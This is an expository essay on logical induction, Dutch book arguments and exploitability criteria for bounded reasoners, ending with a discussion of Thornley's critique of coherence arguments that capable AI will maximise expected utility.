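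A trader can gain from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

The gains also need not be certain. Suppose the axioms cannot refute a sentence, but its price falls towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than 1 dollar in total but collects an unlimited number of shares, and on every day there is a plausible world in which all of them pay. The trader therefore exploits the reasoner by the definition above. In this respect the test is stricter than de Finetti's, which excludes only sure losses.

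A sequence of daily prices satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A reasoner with such prices is called a logical inductor.

### A trader that profits from the digits of pi

Suppose a reasoner prices the sentence "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 5 cents on day n, for every n. The price looks too low, since about one digit in ten is a 7. But this version of the example is too easy for the trader, because a program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n. A fast trader can therefore compute each digit and buy only the true sentences.

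Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. Ack(1, 1) is 3, Ack(2, 2) is 7 and Ack(3, 3) is 61, while Ack(4, 4) has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentence for day n is still quick to write down, because it gives the position as a formula. Nobody knows a fast way to predict the digit.

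If the reasoner prices each of these sentences at 5 cents, a trader that buys one share gains 95 cents when the digit is a 7 and loses 5 cents otherwise. 7s turn up 10 per cent of the time, so the trader's average gain is 0.1 × 95 − 0.9 × 5 = 5 cents a share. A hundred shares cost 5 dollars and pay about 10 dollars.

A trader that bought a share every day would still not exploit the reasoner. The deductive process takes longer and longer to reach each new digit, so unsettled shares would pile up. By day 1,000 it would have settled only the first three sentences, all of them false. In one plausible world the remaining 997 would be false too, and the trader's net worth there would be −50 dollars. This figure would fall by 5 cents each day, so the trader's possible losses would have no limit.

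The trader can solve this by holding at most one unsettled share at a time. It buys a share, waits until the deductive process has settled it, and then buys a share in the sentence for the current day. The table shows the trader's position just after it buys a new share, assuming that the 7s turn up as listed.

| Shares settled | 7s among them | Gain on settled shares | Net worth if the new share loses | Net worth if it pays |
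|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | −$0.05 | $0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | $0 | −$0.05 | $0.95 |
| 100 | 10 | $5 | $4.95 | $5.95 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $50 | $49.95 | $50.95 |

The trader can lose more than 5 cents if it has bad luck at the start. For example, it loses a dollar if none of the first 20 digits it bets on is a 7. But if the proportion of 7s among its purchases tends to 10 per cent, its net worth can rise without limit and cannot fall below some fixed amount.

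The example needs an assumption about the digits to guarantee that proportion, because the trader chooses which sentences to buy by when earlier ones settle, and 7s might be rarer among those sentences than in general. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency 10 per cent if, in the long run, 10 per cent of the sentences are true in every infinite selection that a fast program can make using the reasoner's prices. The trader's purchases are such a selection, so if the digits at these positions are pseudorandom, the trader exploits any reasoner that stays at 5 cents.

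This trader must meet two conditions to be legitimate. First, its orders must vary continuously with the price, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying a whole share to buying nothing. It can buy a whole share at 6 cents or less, nothing at 8 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between, such as half a share at 7 cents. Second, it must find out which shares have settled without exceeding its time limit. On day n it spends only a limited number of steps checking each old sentence, and it treats any share it has not finished checking as unsettled. It may therefore wait longer than necessary, but it never takes on more risk than intended.

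The longer the digits take to become known, the more slowly the trader gains. Suppose the deductive process settled the sentence for day n on day 10n. The trader would buy on day 1, day 10, day 100 and so on. By day 1,000,000, six of its purchases would have settled, for an average total gain of 30 cents. With the actual Ackermann digits, the trader would wait longer than the age of the universe for its fourth purchase to settle. It would still count as exploiting the reasoner, because the definition sets no deadline for the gains.

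Another trader does the opposite, selling shares when the price is clearly above 10 cents. The price a logical inductor sets on day n for that day's sentence must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the deductive process has computed a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to 0 or 1 dollar.

### How the algorithm finds the prices

There are infinitely many fast traders, so the reasoner cannot guard against them one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that combines them into a single trader, called the trading firm, and sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing.

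The algorithm first lists the traders by going through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the trader places that order, and otherwise it does nothing that day. The list contains only fast traders, and it includes all of them because some polynomial limits each one's running time. The kth trader starts on day k, so the algorithm deals with only n traders on day n.

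Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. A trader with a budget of b dollars may trade freely as long as its losses don't exceed b in any plausible world. If an order could break this limit, the algorithm shrinks the whole order until it fits. Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar has already lost 60 cents in its worst plausible world, and today's order could lose another 80 cents there. The trader has 40 cents left, so the algorithm halves the order. If a trader's possible losses have already reached its budget, the trader stops trading.

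The algorithm cannot determine in advance how large a budget a trader needs, so it makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. If a trader's losses never exceed some limit, the copies with budgets above that limit trade exactly as the original does.

The trading firm adds up the orders of all the copies, giving less weight to copies that are later on the list or have larger budgets. Trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so trader 3 with a budget of 4 dollars gets 1/128. These weights limit the firm's total loss to 2 dollars. The sum includes infinitely many budgets, but the algorithm can compute a size above which a larger budget makes no difference, and can then combine the remaining copies.

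Finally, the algorithm chooses the day's prices. A rule adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then limits the result to between 0 and 1 dollar. The firm's orders change continuously with prices, so the rule is continuous too, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. If the firm buys shares of a sentence at those prices, the sentence's price must be 1 dollar, because otherwise the rule would raise it. If the firm sells shares of a sentence, the price must be 0, because otherwise the rule would lower it. Buying at 1 dollar or selling at 0 cannot make a profit in any world.

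For example, suppose the firm trades only one sentence and wants to buy 2 − 5x shares when the price is x dollars. It would buy one share at 20 cents, sell one at 60 cents, and do nothing at 40 cents, so the fixed point is 40 cents. If it wanted to buy 2 − x shares, it would buy at every price from 0 to 1 dollar, and the fixed point would be 1 dollar. The firm could not profit at that price, because a share pays at most 1 dollar.

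Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists but does not produce it, and its prices may be irrational. The algorithm therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough that the firm's order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It can check each list in finite time because the order involves finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values.

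The firm's total gains over all days are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Suppose trader k exploited the reasoner. Its losses would be bounded, so one of its budgeted copies would also gain without limit, since starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its net worth by only a fixed amount. The firm would receive a constant fraction of these gains and lose at most 2 dollars on all its other copies, so its own gains would be unlimited too. But they stay below 1 dollar, so no fast trader exploits the reasoner.

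Individual traders can still make money. Together, the two bounds on the firm imply that the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, which is 98,304 dollars for trader 10 with a budget of 5 dollars. The limit is therefore looser for traders later in the list, and the algorithm can list them in any computable order.

### Properties that follow from the criterion

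Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that they designed logical inductors to meet only two demands, that a program can compute the prices and that no fast trader can exploit them. Ten other properties they wanted from a reasoner with limited computing power follow from these two. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any reasoner without the property in question.

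#### Coherence in the limit

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. The trader would gain at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40.

A logical inductor's limiting prices are coherent, although its prices on any particular day may not be. By a 1964 result of Haim Gaifman, it is enough to show that the prices of theorems approach 1 dollar, the prices of refutable sentences approach 0, and the price of "one or the other" for two incompatible sentences approaches the sum of their prices. One trader enforces the first condition by buying an underpriced theorem every day after its proof appears, and another enforces the second by selling refuted sentences. For the third, suppose two incompatible sentences cost 30 and 20 cents, but "one or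 the other" costs 60. A trader sells the combined sentence and buys the two separate ones. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, the payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents each time.

If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1 dollar. The trader that collected ever cheaper shares in an irrefutable sentence keeps the limit above 0, and a similar trader that sells shares keeps it below 1. So if the usual axioms do not settle P versus NP, a logical inductor that learns from them will never become certain about it.

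#### Learning patterns before they are proved

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve on theorems. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and raise a sentence's price to 1 dollar when its proof appears. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but never before the deductive process had proved it.

A logical inductor does better on sequences of theorems that a fast program can write down. Its price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 dollar, even if the proof comes much later. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this as a general rule. The deductive process can still prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" for each n by running the program, though this may take until long after day n. If the day-n prices of these sentences kept falling below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and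 repeat, gaining at least 5 cents each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before he could prove it.

The same argument works for relationships between sentences. Suppose that for each n the axioms prove that exactly one of three sentences is true, but finding out which one takes a long time. The sum of the three sentences' prices on day n tends to 1 dollar as n grows. If the sum is too low, a trader buys one share of each sentence, and if the sum is too high, the trader sells one of each. The theorem extends to more complicated constraints. If exactly three of seven sentences are true in each group, their prices come to total about 3 dollars, even while the reasoner has little idea which three are true.

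Logical inductors can also learn that their own axioms are reliable. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence "there is no contradiction in Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" is provable for each n, and its price on day n tends to 1 dollar as n grows. Gödel showed that a consistent Peano arithmetic cannot prove the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so the price of that sentence stays below 1 dollar even in the limit. Some philosophers have wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general claim after seeing every instance of it confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this for every such claim and also be coherent in the limit.

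These results concern infinite sequences of sentences. For a single sentence such as the Riemann hypothesis, the criterion determines only the limit of the price, which is 1 dollar if the axioms behind the deductive process prove the sentence. It gives no basis for judging whether 95 cents was a good price in 2016, because changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the criterion holds.

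#### Calibration

A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true. One can test a logical inductor on a sequence of sentences, one for each day, that the axioms either prove or disprove, by looking only at the days on which that day's sentence costs about 80 cents. If there are infinitely many such days and the proportion of true sentences among them approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent. If the limit were 90 per cent, a trader could buy shares on those days and gain about 10 cents a share on average. It would spread its money thinly over many sentences so that a few false ones in a row could not ruin it.

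The proportion of true sentences at a given price does not always approach a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own hard-to-compute digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A sensible reasoner prices each sentence at 50 cents, but after a block of a billion true sentences, most of those priced so far will be true, and a few blocks later most may be false. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

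Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner can price sentences it is sure of at 80 cents to offset false ones it has priced too high. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. If a fast program selects infinitely many of the sentences, possibly using the prices, and the difference between the average price of the selected sentences and the proportion of them that are true approaches a limit, that limit is zero. A trader could profit from any other limit by buying or selling the selected sentences.

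#### Trust in its own later prices

The axioms can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices, so some sentences are about the reasoner's own future prices. On day n, a logical inductor's price for the sentence of day n comes to match the price it expects to give that sentence on a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from other properties, but an example shows how a trader could profit from a mismatch. Suppose a sentence costs 40 cents today and the reasoner expects it to cost 60 cents next month. This expectation is itself the price of a bundle of shares, in sentences such as "next month's price is above 50 cents", which together pay whatever next month's price turns out to be. The trader buys the sentence for 40 cents and sells the bundle for 60. Next month it sells the sentence for almost exactly what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps about 20 cents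 whatever the price is.

A conditional version also holds. Roughly, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence today, conditional on later pricing it above 95 cents, is at least 95 per cent, even if today's unconditional price is low.

The condition has to allow for sentences that refer to their own price. One example is the sequence whose nth sentence is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the price on day n were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the sentence would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. The price on day n therefore tends to 80 cents, so closely that traders cannot tell which side it is on. The proportion of true sentences in the sequence also repeatedly returns to about 80 per cent. The proof of the conditional version handles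 such cases by using a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, as traders must.

### What the guarantees cost

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Each day it runs more traders for longer, then tries lists of prices one by one, checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. An order that covers 100 sentences has more than 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They describe their method as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty.

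Protecting the reasoner against fewer traders can make the construction faster. It works equally well for traders that run in linear time, whose steps grow in proportion to n, but the resulting prices may lack some of the properties above. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using a narrow subject, a limited collection of such simple traders, and a standard approximation method for finding stable prices. They leave open whether this would predict well in practice.

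Another limitation is that there is no general way to compute how long the reasoner needs to get a price right, and a faster algorithm would not change this. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin and compute a day after which the price, if the sentence is provable, stays within that margin of 1 dollar. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the computed one, on which the price is below 1 dollar by more than the margin. Exactly one search succeeds: the first if the sentence is provable, and the second if it is not, because the price then settles below 1 dollar. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe all computations, so the supposed program cannot exist.

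Garrabrant and colleagues also state that the algorithm "is not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it does not choose what to think about. A user who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on relevant sentences. Similarly, the agent in Lipman's example needs a good price for one sentence about the square root of 2 before choosing between the box and the 100 dollars, but cannot make the algorithm focus on that sentence or finish in time.

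## What each standard excludes and why a limited reasoner should accept it

Suppose a reasoner prices a share in an unproved sentence A at 40 cents and a share in "not A" at 30 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the prices should add up to a dollar. An observer who is allowed to use impossible worlds can still represent these prices as beliefs. De Finetti's standard rules them out immediately. The logical induction criterion rules them out only if the reasoner keeps making such errors forever and a fast trader can keep finding them.

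### Impossible worlds fit any prices

Here are three ways to represent the two prices as probabilities of worlds:

| Sentences true in the world | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and "not A" | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Only A | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Only "not A" | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

In every model, the worlds where A is true have a total probability of 0.4, and those where "not A" is true have 0.3.

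An observer can do the same for any finite list of prices between 0 and 1 dollar. The observer picks a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and calls each sentence true if its price in dollars is above u. Each sentence then comes out true with probability equal to its price, so a sentence priced at 40 cents is true with probability 0.4. Each value of u gives a truth assignment, a list of which sentences are true. The assignment changes only when u passes one of the prices, so m prices need at most m + 1 assignments, and the price list is a weighted average of them. Model 1 comes from this method.

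The proof never uses the meaning of the sentences, so impossible worlds on their own exclude only prices below 0 or above 1 dollar. A modeller who wants to exclude the list must add an axiom, for instance that exactly one of A and "not A" is true in every world. The two prices would then have to add up to 1 dollar. Lipman's conditions do exclude some agents, but they concern how an agent's choices after receiving different information fit together.

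### Errors that bookies and fast traders can profit from

A bookie who buys one share in each sentence pays 70 cents and collects a dollar, so de Finetti's standard excludes the list. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the standard geometrically. Prices are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of truth assignments that obey logic. Here one such assignment makes A true and the other makes "not A" true, and their weighted averages form the line on which the prices add up to 1 dollar. The list's prices, (0.40, 0.30), lie below that line.

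If a list lies outside the set of averages, a flat boundary can be drawn between them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary gives the bookie's order, in this case equal numbers of shares in A and "not A". The paper measures a list's exploitability by the largest profit a bookie can guarantee when trading at most one share in total. Buying half a share in each sentence costs 35 cents and pays 50, so the list's exploitability is 15 cents. If each sentence were priced at 49 cents, it would be 1 cent.

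The logical induction criterion does not rule out any prices on a single day. Suppose the reasoner prices A at 40 cents and "not A" at 30 cents today, then corrects the prices tomorrow. A trader who buys one share of each will receive a dollar and gain 30 cents, or 300 dollars on a thousand pairs, but the gains end when the prices are corrected. If the pair cost 70 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one on each of those days and gain at least 30 cents each time without risk. A logical inductor can therefore make an error this large about A on only finitely many days.

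A logical inductor can still have incoherent prices for some sentence every day. We can change two prices of any logical inductor on each day n by picking a new sentence more than 2ⁿ symbols long and setting its price to 40 cents and the price of its negation to 30. Every polynomial in n eventually falls below 2ⁿ, so a fast trader has time to order that day's sentence on only finitely many days. The altered prices also give the trader no information about anything else, because they are always 40 and 30. So no fast trader exploits the new prices, although a Dutch book exists against them every day.

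### Every logical inductor as a market

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm produces a logical inductor, but their proof doesn't show what other inductors look like. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answers that question in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*. He wanted a result like the representation theorems for expected utility, which apply to every agent that satisfies the axioms, even one that doesn't calculate expected utilities.

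In Wentworth's market, each participant has a budget and places an order that depends on the day's prices. The market clears if every share bought by one participant is sold by another. He proves that for any logical inductor there is such a market, containing every polynomial-time trader, that clears at the inductor's prices every day. The market needs one extra participant, M, whose orders balance the others'.

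1. List all pairs of a fast trader and a whole-dollar budget. As in the algorithm, each pair stands for a copy of the trader that may not lose more than the budget. The jth copy starts on day j, so only finitely many copies trade on any one day.
2. Each copy's possible gains have some limit. If the trader never risks more than the budget, the copy trades exactly as the trader does, and no fast trader with bounded losses can gain without limit against a logical inductor. If the trader does risk more at some point, the copy shrinks that order and then stops, and finitely many orders can gain only a finite amount.
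3. Let b be the budget of copy j and G the limit on its gains. Multiply all its orders by 1/(2ʲ × (1 + b + G)). The copy can then neither gain nor lose more than 1/2ʲ dollars, so all the copies together can neither gain nor lose more than 1 dollar.
4. Let M place the exact opposite of the copies' combined order. All orders now cancel at the inductor's prices. M loses what the copies gain, which is at most 1 dollar, so M never runs out of money if its budget is 2 dollars.

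Wentworth requires only that the traders' total budget be finite, which is not quite enough because infinitely many limited gains can add up to an unlimited one. The weights in step 3 deal with this by shrinking a copy's orders when its possible gains are large.

The converse also holds. If a fast trader exploited the prices, M would have to pay out the trader's unlimited gains and would exceed any budget.

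Without the limit on M's budget, the theorem would exclude nothing, just as the representation by impossible worlds does. M can place the opposite order at any prices, including 40 and 30 cents every day. But at those prices M would lose 30 cents a day by selling a pair of shares to some trader, and it would eventually run out of money.

Like Savage's theorem, the result shows that everything satisfying a condition has a description of a certain form. It is also an "as if" result, since an inductor need not contain a market. But Savage derives probabilities from choices, while Wentworth starts with probabilities, given as prices. An observer also could not normally work out the weights, because the limit on a copy's gains depends on all future prices.

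Wentworth points out that the budgets can be chosen freely and that the choice of M is even less constrained. Logical inductors can therefore disagree widely. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example. Let P be a logical inductor, and let the sentence for day n be "P's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents". P's price for the day's sentence tends to 50 cents. Let Q be an inductor over the same deductive process that also cannot be exploited by traders with enough time to compute P's prices. These traders can find out whether each sentence is true, so Q's price tends to 1 dollar for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The gap between P's and Q's prices for the day's sentence therefore tends to 50 cents.

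The average of the two is not a logical inductor. Its price is about 75 cents when the sentence is true and 25 cents when it is false, so a trader gains about 25 cents a share by buying when the price is high and selling when it is low. A reasoner that can't decide between two inductors therefore can't safely average their prices. The average of two coherent price lists, by contrast, is always coherent.

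### Why an inductor's final prices fail the criterion

A logical inductor's prices converge to coherent limits, but a reasoner that somehow knew these limits and quoted them every day would not meet the logical induction criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, proves that no unchanging price list can meet it.

If the constant prices break the rules for "and", "or" and "not", a trader can repeat the same riskless trade every day. If they obey the rules, the argument uses a series of sentences, each of which the axioms leave unsettled even given the answers to the earlier ones. The first three sentences have eight combinations of true and false. Exactly one combination is right, so the eight prices add up to a dollar and at least one is 12.5 cents or less. The first ten sentences have 1,024 combinations, and at least one costs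 a tenth of a cent or less.

A trader goes through the combinations in order. Each day it sells what it holds and spends 1 dollar on shares in the next combination. Because prices never change, each sale returns the dollar, so the trader can never be down by more than 1 dollar. When it holds the cheapest of the 1,024 combinations, it has at least 1,000 shares, all of which pay in some plausible world. Longer combinations give larger holdings, so its possible gains have no limit. This strategy doesn't work against the inductor itself because the inductor's prices still move, and yesterday's purchase may be worth less when the trader sells it.

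The puzzle arises because the definition of exploiting counts gains in worlds that need not be the real one. The trader always sells its shares before it learns whether they pay. Even in a world where its shares are sometimes worth a fortune, it is down a dollar on most days. Diffractor suggests two weaker definitions. One counts only gains that occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other requires the trader's net worth to tend to infinity, but a comment on the post sketches why constant prices would still be exploitable under it. A trader can spend 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on buying ever longer conjunctions, each chosen so that its price is no more than the amount spent on it. The trader then owns at least one share in each. If all the sentences are true together, its wealth tends to infinity even though it has spent at most a dollar.

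Abram Demski, another researcher on logical induction, has described unpublished work on a weaker criterion, under which a trader counts as exploiting the prices only if it actually makes money. Constant prices can meet this criterion. According to Demski, a pricing method that meets it for every possible deductive process also meets the original one. He credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof and says the result is stated roughly and may need further technical conditions. If it holds, an inductor's limiting prices pass the weaker test only because they already reflect what their own deductive process will publish. A method that has to learn from whatever process it faces would get no benefit from the weaker criterion, and would keep the properties that depend on merely possible gains, such as never becoming certain of a sentence that the axioms leave open.

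Demski doesn't consider the puzzle a serious objection, and thinks that Garrabrant and colleagues should have defined the criterion for all deductive processes at once. That seems right, since we want a logical inductor because we don't know the answers in advance.

### Deriving expected utility from generalised Dutch books

The criterion constrains prices, but an agent also needs preferences between options. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), Demski tried to derive both probabilities and utilities from a single Dutch book argument, which he hoped to adapt later to agents with limited computing power. The agent ranks propositions by how much it would like them to be true. Demski extends these preferences to imaginary money and to contracts that pay it if a proposition is true.

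A bookie gives the agent a starting position and offers it a series of trades. The bookie then tests propositions to see which are true, and the contracts pay out. Roughly, the agent regrets the game if it ends up no better off than if it had kept its starting position. A generalised Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that the agent regrets however the tests come out, and that leaves it strictly worse off in at least one case.

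Demski proves several of the usual axioms by finding such strategies:

- **Transitivity.** Suppose the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. The bookie gives it A, swaps A for B and B for C, and then charges a small fee to return A.
- **Averaging.** Suppose A and B cannot both be true, the agent likes A at least as much as B, and it prefers "A or B" to either. The bookie gives it A, charges a fee to switch to "A or B", and then tests which one is true. The agent ends up with A or B, minus the fee.
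- **Probability.** Demski defines the probability of a proposition as the value to the agent of a contract that pays 1 dollar if it is true. If these values did not add up properly, the bookie could profit by trading contracts singly in one direction and together in the other.

From these he derives the rule for expected utility. If A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.4 and value 4, then "A or B" must have value (0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4)/0.6 = 6. Conversely, an agent can avoid all generalised Dutch books if its preferences follow this rule and it gives every possibility a positive probability. The probabilities and utilities may be infinitely small or large, which Savage's axioms do not allow.

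Scott Garrabrant had two objections to the project. He doubted that Dutch books had led to the invention of logical inductors, and suggested that formal justifications follow theories rather than create them, though he did not press this point. His main objection was that limiting the bookie would not address the hard part of decision theory for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. He thought it made sense that a weaker Dutch book condition helped with logical uncertainty, which is a problem of probability theory with limited resources, but he did not think decision theory for such an agent was just expected utility theory with limited resources.

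Demski replied that he found the foundations of expected utility less solid than Garrabrant did, and that the parts that resist a Dutch book justification might point to a more general theory. He also argued that a justification found afterwards can still produce new ideas, as he thought the theory explaining one family of machine-learning classifiers had done. He hoped for a more modest result than Garrabrant had in mind, a decision theory for logically uncertain agents whose plans stay consistent over time.

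The 2017 proofs reproduce a classical theory for agents without computing limits, so they do not settle the disagreement. Demski was uneasy about them because they need a long list of assumptions about money, and he wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different theory. A comment on the post gives an example. In John Quiggin's version of regret theory, a bookie who makes a series of offers must keep the earlier ones open. The agent can then return to its original option without paying, so the argument for transitivity fails.

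### Other representations of the same choices

An agent can satisfy every axiom without having the probabilities that a representation theorem assigns to it. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

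An agent's choices can be described using degrees of belief that don't add up to 1. If we replace every probability with its square, and the agent weights each utility by the square root of its degree of belief, it makes the same choices as before. In Lipman's example, the agent then believes to degree 0.81 that the box is full and to degree 0.01 that it is empty, for a total of 0.82. The box is still worth √0.81 × 200 = 180 dollars to the agent. We therefore couldn't distinguish the two descriptions from any record of its choices.

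In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Edward Elliott asks whether such alternatives describe different minds or are the same description in another notation, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Until someone answers this, he argues, it is unclear what it means to say that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities. The difference does not matter for predicting choices, but it does matter for inferring from those choices how confident an agent is in a conjecture. These alternatives add to the freedom that Lipman's theorem leaves in the payoffs of impossible worlds.

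### Refusing to bet

Dutch book arguments assume that the agent accepts every bet at its stated prices. A bookie who finds the prices 40 and 30 cents gains nothing if the agent declines to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book only in passing, and philosophers still debate what he meant to show and whether a sound version of the argument exists.

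An agent might also intend the two prices only as the most it will pay. If it pays up to 40 cents for A and up to 30 cents for "not A", it will sell A for 70 cents or more, because selling A for 70 cents has the same result as buying "not A" for 30. It therefore gives A a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.7 and accepts a bet only when it looks good at every probability in that range. The list of prices that de Finetti excludes is then quite sensible for an agent that has not worked out whether A is true.

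Such an agent can still miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers it a share in A for 45 cents and then a share in "not A" for 45 cents. It may refuse both, although together they cost 90 cents and pay a dollar. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Adam Elga uses a similar pair of bets to argue that rational agents should have exact probabilities. He considers the reply that refusing the first share narrows the agent's range, because if A is not worth 45 cents, its probability is between 0.4 and 0.45. The agent should then buy "not A". Elga objects that the agent would be changing its opinion of A without new evidence.

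His argument shows that refusing bets leaves an agent worse off, but by less than a Dutch book does. The agent forgoes a gain of 10 cents, whereas de Finetti's agent loses 30 cents. An agent short of computing time may reasonably accept this on some bets, since it would otherwise have to settle on an exact probability with no good way to choose one.

A logical inductor can't refuse a trade, because under the criterion it must trade with everyone at one price. Garrabrant and colleagues use trading to define good beliefs, not to predict what agents do in markets. A reasoner that never bets can still ask whether a trader would exploit its probabilities.

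### Time limits and distant guarantees

None of the arguments so far requires traders to run in polynomial time in particular. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that waiting longer makes up part of the difference between time limits. If we look at an ordinary logical inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth number is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, its prices on those days form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. When n is large, a polynomial-time trader has more steps on day 2 to the power 2ⁿ than an exponential-time trader has on day n, so it could copy any exponential-time trader that succeeded. Since no polynomial-time trader succeeds, no exponential-time trader does either.

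However, the fifth price list would not come until day 4,294,967,296, after almost 12 million years. The choice of time limit can make a large difference on any given day, as it does for the inductors P and Q, whose prices stay 50 cents apart. The criterion gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Polynomial time is a convenient convention, and a real reasoner faces opponents with a fixed number of computers.

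The criterion does not depend on what happens on any finite number of days, so no finite record of prices could show whether a reasoner meets it.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does a little better than the criterion requires, because it also caps each trader's gains. Suppose the tenth trader buys one share each of A and "not A" whenever they cost 70 cents or less together, gaining at least 30 cents per pair. With a budget of 1 dollar it can gain at most 6,144 dollars, so the algorithm can underprice the pair this way on at most 20,480 days, or 56 years. A trader equally early on the list that buys a thousand pairs a day would reach its limit much sooner.

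The best reason for a limited reasoner to accept the criterion is that violating it means missing a pattern the reasoner could have found, not that it means losing money. A fast trader uses only the reasoner's prices and a modest amount of computation, so if it can profit forever, the reasoner could have found the pattern by running the same program. De Finetti's bookie, by contrast, may rely on a calculation that the reasoner had no time to do. However, this reason supports the criterion only as a minimum standard for the long run.

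### Whether capable AI will become unexploitable

A well-known argument in AI safety uses exploitability to predict behaviour. Its premises are that an agent not maximising expected utility will accept trades that leave it worse off, and that highly capable AI systems will not accept such trades. The conclusion is that these systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem supports the first step. Savage's theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's connect axioms to expected utility and do not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern exploitation, but they constrain an agent's probabilities and not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that policies which no other policy beats in every respect maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent can compare all its options.

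Thornley focuses on this assumption, called completeness. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If the extra dollar doesn't do this, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Demski thought having to choose something was a decent justification for completeness. Thornley answers that an agent can pick arbitrarily without being indifferent.

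The usual argument for completeness is that an agent with a gap in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose the agent can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. Since it doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, it may move on. Since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, it may then take the egg and lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that moves on takes the album. If the agent knows in advance which trades are coming, reasons backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

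The policy also helps the agent that refused a share in A for 45 cents. Ending up with nothing is worse than the certain 10 cents it passed up, so under the policy it should buy "not A", which it can do without changing its opinion of A. The drawback is that its choices now depend on past offers that no longer affect what it can win.

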